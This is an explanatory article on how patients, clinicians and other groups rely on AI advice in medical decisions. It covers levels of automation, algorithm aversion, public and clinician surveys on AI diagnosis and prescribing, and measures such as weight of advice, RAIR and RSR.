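# Expertise and reliance on AI advice in high-stakes medical decisions

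## Levels of AI support and kinds of expertise

Reliance on AI advice means whether a person making a decision follows an AI system's output, moves part of the way towards it, or rejects it. In medicine, these decisions include whether a shadow on a chest X-ray is a tumour, whether a patient needs surgery and which drug to prescribe. Those who receive the advice range from hospital specialists to patients using a phone. Psychologists, computer scientists and physicians all study the subject, and most of their work addresses the worry that people may follow an AI when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right. How often either happens depends partly on how much of the decision the software performs and partly on what the user knows.

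### The ladder of support

AI support can be divided into five levels by how much of a decision the AI performs. At the lowest level, none, a person does everything. At the information level, the software gathers or summarises data but proposes nothing. At the recommendation level, it proposes an answer, which has no effect until a person acts on it. At the decision with override level, its answer takes effect unless a person stops it. At the decision alone level, its answer takes effect without review.

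The idea comes from engineering. In 1951 Paul Fitts, a psychologist, published a list of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (responding quickly, reasoning deductively). According to the textbook O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the popular view at the time of the next step was that a system was either automated or it was not. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on steering underwater vehicles from a distance, offered a graded scale instead. It has ten levels, which Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reprint in a later version. The five steps line up with it roughly like this:

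| Step | Closest of the ten levels | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | The person takes every decision and action |
| Information | No direct counterpart | Software collects or summarises data but proposes nothing |
| Recommendation | 2 to 5 | Software offers all the options, a few, or one; at level 5 it also carries out the option once a person approves |
| Decision with override | 6 | Software acts after a limited time in which a person can veto |
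| Decision alone | 7 to 10 | Software acts; the levels differ in whether and when a person hears about it |

A later paper helps fill the gap in the second row. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Each function has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can be high on one scale and low on another. At the information step of the ladder, the software does much of the acquiring and analysing, and a person does all of the deciding and acting. Parasuraman and colleagues also argue that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so designers should judge a level of automation first by its consequences for human performance, and then by how reliable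 the automation is and how much harm its errors do.

Critics have complained that a single ladder assumes more automation must mean less human control. A critique on the STS Roundtable website makes this point and adds that Sheridan himself, in 2000, was surprised at how seriously readers had taken his levels. The complaint is fair, since extensive automation can leave a doctor with extensive control. For example, software could measure every feature of a patient's skin while her doctor kept the whole choice of treatment. The ladder is still a convenient way to describe who decides, as long as nobody takes it to mean that every system should reach the top level.

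### One mole, five steps

Suppose a woman shows her family doctor a mole on her forearm that has darkened since the spring. He can have it cut out and sent to a laboratory, or leave it and look again in three months. A missed melanoma could kill her, while an unnecessary operation would leave her with a scar and cause her some anxious weeks.

With no AI support, the doctor decides based only on his own examination of the mole. If he misjudges it, no one will catch the error unless he asks a colleague or the woman comes back.

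At the information step, the clinic's software lines up this month's photograph with last year's, measures the mole and marks where the colour has changed. It does not suggest a diagnosis. The doctor sees both the patient's arm and the measurements, and he still makes the decision. He can catch a false measurement by looking at the arm, but he will have more trouble catching an omission, such as a mole on her back that nobody photographed.

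Pakianathan, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, built such a tool for preventing heart disease. Sixteen health professionals looked through a year of synthetic data on activity, sleep, sedentary time and blood pressure, with and without summaries from a language model. They then asked questions of a chat tool whose clinical recommendations the researchers had switched off. The professionals liked the quick overviews, which gave them a starting point for exploring the charts, but they worried about overreliance. This worry is reasonable even when the software recommends nothing, because a summary that highlights some trends and leaves out others narrows what the reader will look at.

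At the recommendation step, the software also tells the doctor that the woman's mole is probably harmless and doesn't need to be removed. The doctor sees both the mole and the advice, and he can refuse the advice. He is the main safeguard against a wrong verdict, but he now verifies an answer instead of producing one. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) points out that these are different tasks. A doctor who reads "harmless" before he looks at the mole may search it for signs that it is harmless.

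Under decision with override, the software closes the case itself and notifies the doctor, who has a day to reopen it. He can view the photograph with one click but doesn't have to. If he does nothing, the decision stands, so a doctor too busy to read the notice lets through any error the software made. Ignoring a recommendation would instead leave the patient waiting.

Under decision alone, the woman photographs the mole with her phone and gets advice from an app that she doesn't need an appointment. No clinician sees the picture, so if the advice is wrong, only she can correct it, by doubting the app enough to see a doctor anyway.

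Researchers have studied some of these steps more than others. In many of the systems that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, the software ran the entire analysis and the user only agreed or disagreed with the result. These systems are at levels 4 and 5 of the older scale. None of the researchers in those studies had first investigated whether users wanted help in that form. Much of the evidence on reliance therefore concerns recommendations and may not apply to software that acts unless somebody objects.

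### Who counts as an expert

The family doctor has domain expertise, which is a clinician's knowledge of medicine. He is not a dermatologist, so he has less task expertise, meaning skill at the particular judgement in question, here telling a melanoma from a harmless mole. He lacks technical expertise, which is the knowledge data scientists have of how AI models are built and how they fail, and he probably has no idea how the software's makers trained it. His patient is a layperson, with neither clinical training nor professional knowledge of AI.

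These kinds of knowledge catch different errors. A dermatologist might see at once that the verdict on this mole is wrong. A data scientist might know that the training photographs included few patients with dark skin, and so suspect a whole class of verdicts without being able to judge any single mole. Ziadeh and Knoche report a related difference in what people ask for. Domain experts have less use for an explanation of one recommendation, since they can often decide from the patient's data, and more use for an account of how the model works overall. AI experts want details of how the model performed in training and testing. (Their survey also counts skill in statistics and data analysis as a separate kind of knowledge. Data scientists usually have that too.)

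Research papers use the word "expert" for all of these people, which causes confusion. Gaube and colleagues compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, whom they call "non-experts". These non-experts are qualified or trainee doctors who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists do. In another well-known experiment, discussed below, the experts work in national security rather than medicine. A finding that experts distrust algorithms could come from either kind of study, and it would mean something different in each.

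This literature also includes fewer real clinicians than its subject would suggest. Only 12 of the 41 papers in Ziadeh and Knoche's survey tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for. The others relied on crowd workers, who complete small online jobs for pay, or on data analysts. Most studies that measure expertise ask participants to rate their own, and these ratings can be inaccurate.

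### Wanting, trusting and relying

Studies also differ in what they record about people's dealings with AI. Some ask people to state a preference for how much of the decision the AI should perform. Others measure trust, the belief that the AI's output is dependable, usually with a questionnaire. Still others measure reliance, which can be observed only in behaviour. A person's preference, trust and reliance may not match. The woman with the mole could easily say that she wants a doctor to decide, rate the app as fairly dependable, and then follow the app's advice exactly.

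In the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, trained physicians differed from one another in a similar way. Each physician saw eight cases, each with an X-ray, a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. They rated the quality of the advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

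Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower when they believed an AI had produced it, while internal and emergency physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The supposed source made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses, so radiologists appear to have used the advice in much the same way whether they attributed it to an AI or a colleague. Both groups did better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, radiologists by about 40% and the other physicians by about 38%.

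Gaube and colleagues suggest several explanations. The gap in ratings may have been too small to affect a decision, or the ratings may not have reflected what the radiologists thought, perhaps because they gave the answer they felt a radiologist ought to give. The experiment also ran online with no patient at risk, and the sample leaned towards less experienced physicians. None of these explanations makes the questionnaire a good substitute for measuring behaviour, and the possibility that people adjust their answers is another reason to observe what they do.

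Overreliance is following wrong AI advice when one's own judgement was, or would have been, right. The family doctor overrelies if he correctly suspects melanoma but drops the idea because the AI's answer is "harmless". Underreliance is rejecting correct advice when one's own judgement is wrong, as when he thinks a mole is nothing and dismisses a correct warning. Deference is adopting the AI's answer without an independent check. A person who defers may well be right, because the AI may be right, but won't catch the AI's mistakes.

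A wrong answer after wrong advice does not by itself prove overreliance. In the X-ray experiment, about 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was inaccurate. Some of them might have misread those X-rays without advice, but there is no way to tell which, because they gave only one diagnosis per case. Researchers usually address this by asking for one answer before the advice and another after it. Measures such as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance require both answers.

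Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own observations, underlies many cases of overreliance. In their survey, Ziadeh and Knoche count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested crowd workers on matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, while all four that did not find the bias tested domain experts on tasks from their own work. Their explanation is that people with no reason to care don't bother to check. That is plausible, but the experts were both more knowledgeable and more motivated than the crowd workers, and a comparison across studies can't separate the two effects.

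### Aversion and appreciation

Long before hospitals had AI, psychologists were asking why people refuse to use formulas that predict better than they do. One review of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour found algorithms about 10% more accurate than human forecasters on average. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite that review in *Algorithm Aversion*, the paper that named this reluctance. They argue that people forgive a human mistake more readily than the same mistake by a machine. For example, a driver who picks a slow route forgives her own mistake, but she may stop using a satnav that picks the same route.

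They tested this in five studies. In the first, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done in their course, as did a statistical model. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether to be paid for their own estimates or the model's on ten further forecasts, with a dollar bonus for every estimate close enough to the truth. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human.

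Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that ordinary people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person, even though the advice was identical. This preference was weaker when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues had allowed that people may trust an algorithm they have no experience with; the aversion begins once they see it err. Their participants also had to let the algorithm make all ten forecasts or none, which on the ladder is a choice between decision alone and no AI at all. Advice that a person can weigh is a recommendation, and people may welcome an algorithm as an adviser but reject it as a replacement. Similarly, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) later found in *Overcoming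 Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This is closer to the override step, though adjusting a forecast is not the same as vetoing a decision.

Logg and colleagues found that people who made forecasts for a living relied less on algorithmic advice than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. NSI's *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization* (2019), a summary of a talk by Logg, identifies them as the national security professionals mentioned above. A 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen had already found that people with domain expertise used algorithmic forecasts less and did worse because of it. Discounting advice lowers accuracy only when the advice is better than one's own judgement, and the same habit would protect a forecaster from a bad algorithm. The physicians in the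 X-ray experiment showed neither algorithm aversion nor algorithm appreciation in their diagnoses. They tended to agree with the advice they received, regardless of who they thought had given it.

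## Which level of AI support people choose

The experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people take an algorithm's advice more readily than they let it replace them. If the same is true in medicine, people who can choose a level of AI support should favour the middle levels, where the software does much of the work but a person can still refuse the result. Surveys of the American public mostly fit this. It is much less clear whether laypeople, clinicians and data scientists choose differently.

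The best way to find out would be a single experiment in which all three groups face the same safety-critical task and choose from the same levels of AI support. No such experiment seems to have appeared, but researchers have already developed most of its components. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019) offered respondents four ways of doing a task: entirely by AI, with the AI leading and asking for confirmation when appropriate, with the human leading and the AI helping, or without AI. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), participants used a home medication system at three levels of automation instead of imagining them. The system waited for their confirmation, acted but let them undo the action, or acted fully automatically. At each level, they dealt with an on-time dose, a late or missed dose, and a wrong medicine.

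Without a shared experiment, the comparison relies on separate surveys and is therefore weaker. Pollsters have mostly asked the public about diagnosis and treatment in general, while the best figures for clinicians concern prescribing, and the surveys hardly cover data scientists. Groups may answer differently because of what they know, which task they had in mind or how the question was worded. Income and education also complicate the comparison. In a Pew survey described below, 86% of upper-income Americans were open to AI ordering prescription refills, compared with 59% of lower-income Americans. Doctors and data scientists tend to be well paid and highly educated, so they might differ from the average patient even if their professional knowledge had no effect.

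### What the public accepts

The most detailed figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Respondents could say they were open to AI doing each of eight healthcare tasks on its own, with a final human review, or not at all.

| Task | AI on its own (%) | AI with a human's final review (%) | No AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
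| Scheduling an appointment | 29 | 44 | 18 |
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17 | 53 | 21 |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 13 | 56 | 23 |
| Explaining lab results | 8 | 53 | 31 |
| Analysing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Deciding on an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 |
| Making a diagnosis | 3 | 47 | 41 |

(For each task, about a tenth of respondents gave none of these answers.)

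AI with a final human review was the most popular answer for every task except insurance claims. Support for AI on its own fell from 29% for scheduling to 3% for diagnosis, where a mistake could leave a patient seriously ill. About four in ten people rejected AI diagnosis even with a human making the final decision. Physical danger can't fully explain this, because even more people rejected the same arrangement for insurance claims. People may suspect that an insurer would use the software to deny more claims.

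*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a later pair of surveys by the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America, a joint project of a health-policy organisation and a polling company. Of 5,330 US adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment, as long as their doctor could change or override them. Only 9% would want AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. These two options are close to the ladder's "decision with override" and "decision alone" levels.

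Gallup also asked about two specific kinds of decision. For medical images such as X-rays, 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing them if a doctor could override it, and 52% were comfortable with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI. For choosing medication, the figures were 49% and 45%. With no doctor involved, comfort dropped to 13% for images and 11% for medication.

Slightly fewer people were comfortable with a doctor deciding with some help from AI than with AI deciding and a doctor stepping in only to overrule it, even though the doctor gives up more control in the second case. It looks as though about half the public will accept AI in either role if a doctor is involved, while most of the other half dislike both. If so, patients care much more about whether a doctor is involved than about how the doctor and the AI divide the work.

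Respondents may also have pictured an override differently from the ladder's definition, in which the software's answer stands unless the doctor steps in. A patient who hears that her doctor "can" override the AI might reasonably imagine the doctor reading every verdict before it takes effect, but in that arrangement the AI is only making a recommendation. Pew's wording avoids this problem because a human who does a final review has at least looked at the AI's answer.

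Small changes in wording seem to affect the answers considerably. In Pew Research Center's survey, half of respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis, nearly all on condition that a human reviewed it, but only 30% of the same respondents were comfortable with AI in their own care for things like diagnosis and treatment, and 60% were uncomfortable. *Your doctor may already be using AI* (Handler, Nair and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of Americans who are comfortable with their doctor using AI at one in four. The questions that produced low figures mention a doctor but no safeguard, whereas Gallup's 56% came from a question that promised an override. Being "open" to something is also a weaker commitment than being comfortable with it. Given the gap between 30% and 56%, a difference of 10 or 20 points between laypeople and clinicians who answered different questionnaires could come entirely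 from the questions.

The surveys also disagree on which way opinion is moving. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports Gallup results showing that patients are growing more comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions. But in a poll for the Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), 42% of adults were open to AI in their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. Pew found little overall change since 2022 in whether people expect AI to improve patients' health, but the share of adults under 30 who expect it to make health outcomes worse rose from 29% to 45%, while older adults became more hopeful. Younger people use new technology more than older people do, so Pew's finding is some evidence against the idea that familiarity alone will lead people to accept AI.

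### What doctors guess and what they choose

The second West Health-Gallup survey covered 1,007 clinicians. In its best-known result, 36% of doctors thought that most of their patients would be comfortable with AI-driven decisions. This is easy to misread as a measure of the doctors' own comfort, which it doesn't show. Thompson's headline describes patients as "more comfortable than doctors", comparing 56% of patients with the 36% of doctors. Vaidya more carefully describes patients as more open to AI decisions than providers assume.

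The 56% is the share of the public who are comfortable, and the 36% is the share of doctors who agree that most of their patients are, so the 20-point gap doesn't measure how far off doctors are. If every doctor correctly believed that 56% of her patients were comfortable, all of them would agree that most were, and the doctors' figure would be 100%. If every doctor put the share at 49%, only slightly too low, the figure would be zero. A result of 36% therefore suggests that many doctors underestimate their patients' comfort, but it can't show by how much. Some of them may be right, because a doctor's own patients are often older, poorer or sicker than the public that Gallup surveyed.

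*The Clinician's Veto* (2026) is more useful for understanding what clinicians themselves want. It surveyed prescribers and other clinicians on whether they would support AI that prescribes drugs without a clinician's sign-off (decision alone). At most 5% supported this for new prescriptions, regardless of the drug's risk or whether the patient had complex medical problems, and support was no higher for refills of high-risk drugs. The one partial exception was refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex problems, which 23.5% supported.

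About 86% of these clinicians used AI in their current role, and 96% were familiar with generative AI. Evidently a clinician can use AI every day and still refuse to let it prescribe. One reason may be that clinicians' daily use is mostly at the lower levels of support. In the Gallup survey, as Thompson reports, primary care doctors used AI mainly to gather information about medications (78%) and about symptoms and conditions (76%). About half had used it to review test results or images, and half to write clinical notes. These figures reflect what hospitals and software companies offer as well as what doctors prefer, so they are only a rough guide to choice. Only 20% of the clinicians had received formal training in AI, although 89% had used it for work in the past year.

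Clinicians and the public showed rather similar levels of support for letting AI handle prescriptions on its own. Among laypeople, 17% were open to AI ordering refills on its own and 11% were comfortable with AI making medication decisions with no doctor involved. Clinicians gave somewhat more support to the safest refills and somewhat less to new prescriptions. Clinicians may separate safe prescriptions from dangerous ones more sharply than patients do, as their training would suggest, or the difference may come from how the questions were worded. The clinician survey specified the drug's risk and the patient's condition, while the public's questions didn't, and laypeople given the same details might have drawn the same distinctions.

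### Trading accuracy against a doctor

Questions about comfort, however they are worded, don't make people choose between the things they want. A patient can tell a pollster that she wants an accurate AI, a doctor at her side and government approval of the AI, and nobody asks which of them she would give up. Researchers can find out with a conjoint experiment, in which they describe two options that differ in several features at once and the participant has to pick one.

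For example, the woman with the mole might choose between two imaginary visits. In one, the AI is as accurate as a dermatologist and no clinician is present. In the other, the AI is only as accurate as a family doctor, but a clinician goes over the result with her. If she picks the second visit, she gives up some accuracy to have a clinician there. A single choice is weak evidence of what she values, though, because the visits may also differ in other ways, such as who approved the software.

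The researchers get around this by combining the features at random and collecting a very large number of choices. Across thousands of visits, those with a clinician will then have, on average, the same mix of accuracy, approval and training data as those without. If people choose the visits with a clinician more often, the clinician must be the reason. The size of the effect is the difference between two probabilities:

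effect of a clinician = P(visit chosen, given a clinician) − P(visit chosen, given no clinician)

Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. It averages over people as well as over the other features, so a modest effect could mean that everyone cares a little or that a few people care a lot.

Ana Bracic, a political scientist at Michigan State University, and her co-authors used this method in a *JAMA Network Open* study. According to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, 3,000 US adults each evaluated 12 mock visits in December 2024. The visits differed in six features, including how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved or certified the system, and the quality of the data behind it.

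The AI's performance had the largest effect on participants' choices. Describing the AI as equal to or better than medical specialists raised the probability that a participant chose the visit by up to 32.5%, and the presence of a clinician raised it by 18.4%. Participants also preferred systems with Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, Mayo Clinic certification or validation by a local hospital, and systems trained on data that represented the population well.

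The university gives both effects as percentages, but effects in conjoint studies are usually in percentage points. If half of the visits had a clinician, an effect of 18.4 points would mean that people chose those visits about 59% of the time and the others about 41% of the time. A relative increase of 18.4% would make those figures 54% and 46%. Either way, participants often chose a visit with no clinician when it offered other things they valued.

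This result seems to conflict with the Gallup survey, in which hardly anybody wanted AI to decide without review, because the two methods measure different things. Someone who picks one of two AI visits shows only which one she prefers, and she might refuse both if she could see a doctor. The researchers also told participants in the conjoint study how good the AI was. Poll respondents may want a doctor to review the AI partly because they don't know how often it is wrong, and patients looking at an app usually don't know either.

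The comparison between the AI's performance and a clinician's presence also depends on the range of performance levels the researchers chose. The 32.5% is the largest gain from improving the AI's performance, whereas a clinician is either present or absent. If all the systems on offer had been nearly as good as specialists, performance would probably have mattered less. So the study supports the claim that accuracy can outweigh a doctor's presence for many people, but not that it generally will.

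People also want a doctor for reasons other than accuracy. Participants still favoured visits with a clinician when the description included how well the AI performed. They might have wanted a second check, someone to talk to, or both. Pew's figures suggest that wanting someone to talk to is common. Slightly more Americans expect AI to improve the accuracy of diagnoses (29%) than to worsen it (24%), with many unsure. But 47% expect AI to worsen the relationship between patient and doctor, and only 10% expect an improvement.

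Nicholson Price, a law professor and co-author of the study, warns that health systems cannot count on clinicians having the time, skill or training to oversee AI at every visit. Patients who accept AI only if a doctor oversees it may therefore be expecting oversight that a hospital can't always provide.

### How much of a task people hand over

Pew and Gallup asked who should have the final say, while Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked how much of a task people wanted AI to do. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each participant read about one randomly chosen task from each of nine areas of life, including travel, personal finance and physical health. The medical tasks included suggesting a diagnosis from a person's symptoms. For each task, the researchers asked participants to suppose that an AI system could do it completely,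 then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The answers ranged from "none" to "the entire amount".

For medicine and physical health, 10.4% of people (about 30) chose the entire amount of AI support, compared with 25.3% for communication, 21.1% for travel and 10.0% for mental health. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (everything), medicine averaged 1.95, close to "a moderate amount". Mental health averaged 1.51, and nearly a third of people wanted no AI at all for it, more than for any other area.

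The medical figure is close to Gallup's 9%, although the participants were much keener on AI than the general public. About 62% had a positive or very positive attitude to it, and over half used a language model at least once a day. The similar figures don't show that enthusiasm makes no difference to how many people want full automation in medicine, because someone can want AI to do all of a task and still want a person to check it. For example, letting software do all the work of suggesting a diagnosis and then taking the suggestion to a doctor would count as a recommendation on the ladder.

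Wheeler and colleagues also coded 2,156 answers in which participants described in their own words how the AI should do the task. About 66% asked for help or collaboration, 48% asked the AI to do the task or produce the result itself, and roughly a quarter asked for both. One participant wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". The researchers see such answers as evidence that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and the human keeps control of important decisions.

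Only 8.8% of the answers in their own count explicitly asked for review, approval or a right to override, which gives this reading less support than one might expect. Pew's respondents chose human review in large numbers when it was one of three options. People may want oversight without thinking to mention it, particularly in a short answer about how software should do a job. They may also endorse oversight because they see it listed in a questionnaire. If this effect is large, surveys that offer a human reviewer will exaggerate how often patients would ask for one in practice.

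Trust in the AI was the best predictor of wanting more automation. On five-point scales, each extra point of trust was associated with wanting about half a point more automation, after adjusting for the other factors measured. People who had already used AI for the same task also wanted more automation, while people who feared that it would make their lives less fulfilling wanted less. Concern about privacy had no detectable association with the level of automation people wanted after adjusting for the other factors. These are correlations from a single questionnaire, so people may want automation because they trust the AI, or they may report trusting it because they like the idea of having the chore done.

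This survey also comes closest to addressing technical expertise, but its evidence is weak. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI did not predict how much they wanted to automate. However, about 88% rated themselves at least moderately knowledgeable, which left few novices for comparison, and people who know how to use a chatbot may not know how a model fails. Adjusting for trust could also have hidden an effect, if knowledge of AI changes how much people want to automate by changing how much they trust AI. Interviews with data scientists and clinicians, discussed in a later section, provide better evidence of data scientists' views on medical AI.

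### Judging a doctor who uses AI

For most patients, a doctor or hospital will choose the level of AI support, and the patients will have to decide what they think of the doctor. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of US adults consider it extremely or very important that a provider tells them about using AI in their care. A doctor who wrongly believes that most of her patients object to AI has a reason not to tell them she uses it, even though most of them want to be told.

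Wheeler and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted an AI agent, a human worker and a team of the two to complete each task. Average trust across all nine areas of life was 3.41 out of 5 for the human, 3.43 for the team and 3.02 for the AI alone. Participants therefore trusted a human working with AI about as much as a human working alone. Patients in general might be less accepting of a doctor who tells them about using AI, because the participants had mostly positive views of AI and most of the tasks weren't medical.

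How the AI came to be involved may also matter. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) tested this with vignettes, short written stories that participants read and then rate. "Epistemic dependence" means having to rely on an expert's knowledge without being able to check it, as patients usually do. In some stories the expert worked alone, in others the expert chose to consult an AI, and in others the AI came in automatically. The stories also varied in their stakes and in whether the expert succeeded.

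When a medical expert succeeded, participants were more willing to return to one whose AI support was automatic than to one who had worked alone or chosen to consult the AI. Choosing to consult it brought no detectable benefit over working alone. Participants' comments suggest why. Some took a request for help as a sign of uncertainty, inexperience or dependence, while others described automatic support as a safeguard. By this logic, the woman with the mole might think less of a doctor who looks at her arm and then decides to consult an app than of one whose clinic runs every photograph through the same software, even if both doctors see the same result.

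That would be an awkward finding for medicine, because a careful doctor should ask for help when unsure. But the evidence is limited. The analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for patterns instead of testing a prediction they had made beforehand. Making many comparisons produces some differences by chance, so they applied a stricter standard to each one, and only these two of the twelve comparisons met it. Participants also disagreed widely about the successful expert who chose to consult the AI, so the average probably combines people who admired the decision with people who disliked it. The comments came from a small number of people, and a language model helped select them.

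In these stories the expert stayed in charge of the case, and the experiment varied only how the AI became involved. A patient's opinion of her doctor may therefore depend on details the ladder leaves out. It may also differ from her opinion of the AI, since she can think well of the software and still wonder why her doctor needed it.

### Whether laypeople choose to defer

Few laypeople choose the highest level of AI support, where AI decides alone. Only 3% of Pew's respondents were open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, and only 9% of Gallup's wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. If laypeople defer to medical AI more than experts do, as is often claimed, it is probably not because they want AI to take over. Clinicians are also very reluctant to let AI decide alone, and the surveys are too different to show which group is more reluctant.

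However, we can't infer from these answers how laypeople respond to AI advice when no doctor is there. A patient who accepts AI decisions as long as her doctor can override them is relying on the doctor to check the AI. She has not said that she would or could check it herself, and she might accept whatever the AI and the doctor recommend.

People report relying on AI without a doctor more than their stated preferences suggest. In the same Ohio State poll that found openness to AI in decline, 51% of respondents had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a medical professional. The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center describes this as a share of all the adults surveyed. The polling company's headline, SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI*, limits it to people who use AI, so the share of all adults would be smaller. Even that smaller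 share would be hard to reconcile with a public that insists on a doctor's review.

Gallup found a similar mismatch in an earlier survey of more than 5,500 adults. A quarter of Americans had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice, and only 4% of these users strongly trusted its accuracy. Yet the survey implies that about 14 million adults had skipped a visit to a provider after using AI. Some of them may have been right to stay at home, and they may not have followed the advice blindly. But when people skipped a visit because of what the AI told them, no clinician reviewed the AI's answer, and nine in ten people say they don't want that arrangement.

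People can give both kinds of answer without being confused or dishonest. A pollster offers a choice between AI with a doctor and AI without one, and most people sensibly choose to have the doctor. Someone with a worrying symptom late at night may have to choose between AI now and a doctor in three weeks, or between a free answer and an expensive one. She may sincerely prefer a doctor's review and still use AI alone because of the wait or the cost.

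So laypeople's stated choices are evidence against the idea that they want to defer to AI, but don't show whether they actually defer to it. A later section covers experiments that test this much better, by giving laypeople wrong advice and recording how they respond.

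## How reliance on advice is measured and what it gains

Experiments on reliance usually ask people for one answer before the advice and another after it. Psychologists devised this arrangement, called the judge-advisor system, to study advice between people. The judge makes the decision and the advisor only offers an opinion. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them asked for an answer before the advice.

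*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. The participant reads a person's profile, makes a yes-or-no prediction about them and rates her confidence from one to seven. She then sees the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and has to pick out the features the AI highlighted to show that she read it. Finally, she predicts again and rates her confidence again. The researchers treat any change between the two predictions as evidence of the advice's effect.

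### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, which is the fraction of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a family doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a mole is a melanoma. The software estimates 60%, and he revises his estimate to 30%. He has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the software's estimate, so his weight of advice is 0.25. The weight would be 0 if he ignored the software, 1 if he adopted its figure, and negative if he moved away from it.

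Some doctors already receive advice as a numerical estimate. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* describes QCancer, a calculator in the software of British general practitioners that estimates a patient's probability of having cancer. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians estimated how likely patients were to die soon, then saw an estimate from either an algorithm or another clinician. Their average weight of advice was 0.44 for the algorithm and 0.31 for the clinician.

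An average of 0.44 could mean that every clinician moved a bit less than halfway toward the algorithm's figure, or that 44% of them adopted it and the rest ignored it. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites a study in which people tended either to keep their own opinion or, if they were confident in the advisor, to switch to the advised value. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separates these possibilities by reporting both how often people changed their answer and how far they moved when they did.

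The ratio can also be misleading when the advice is close to the first estimate. A doctor who starts at 58%, sees 60% and ends at 62% gets a weight of 2, although he has barely changed his mind. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) left out cases where the gap was below five units and forced the remaining weights to lie between 0 and 1. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, allowed weights from −1 to 1 in an experiment with dermatologists. Setting negative weights to zero hides the people who moved away from the advice, so averages from the two studies aren't strictly comparable.

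A more serious problem is that the weight of advice doesn't show whether the advice was worth following, or whether anyone's decision changed. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, gave 157 British GPs 20 written cases of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. After seeing an algorithm's risk score, the GPs changed their inclination to refer the patient 26% of the time, but they switched their referral decision, which is what matters to the patient, only 3% of the time.

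### RAIR and RSR

For answers that are either right or wrong, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer / all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

RSR = cases where the person kept their own right answer / all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

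RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1. Subtracting RAIR from 1 gives the rate of underreliance, and subtracting RSR from 1 gives the rate of overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because an unchanged answer then doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They doubt that anyone will score 1 on both measures in practice, since some AI errors follow no pattern a person could learn to spot.

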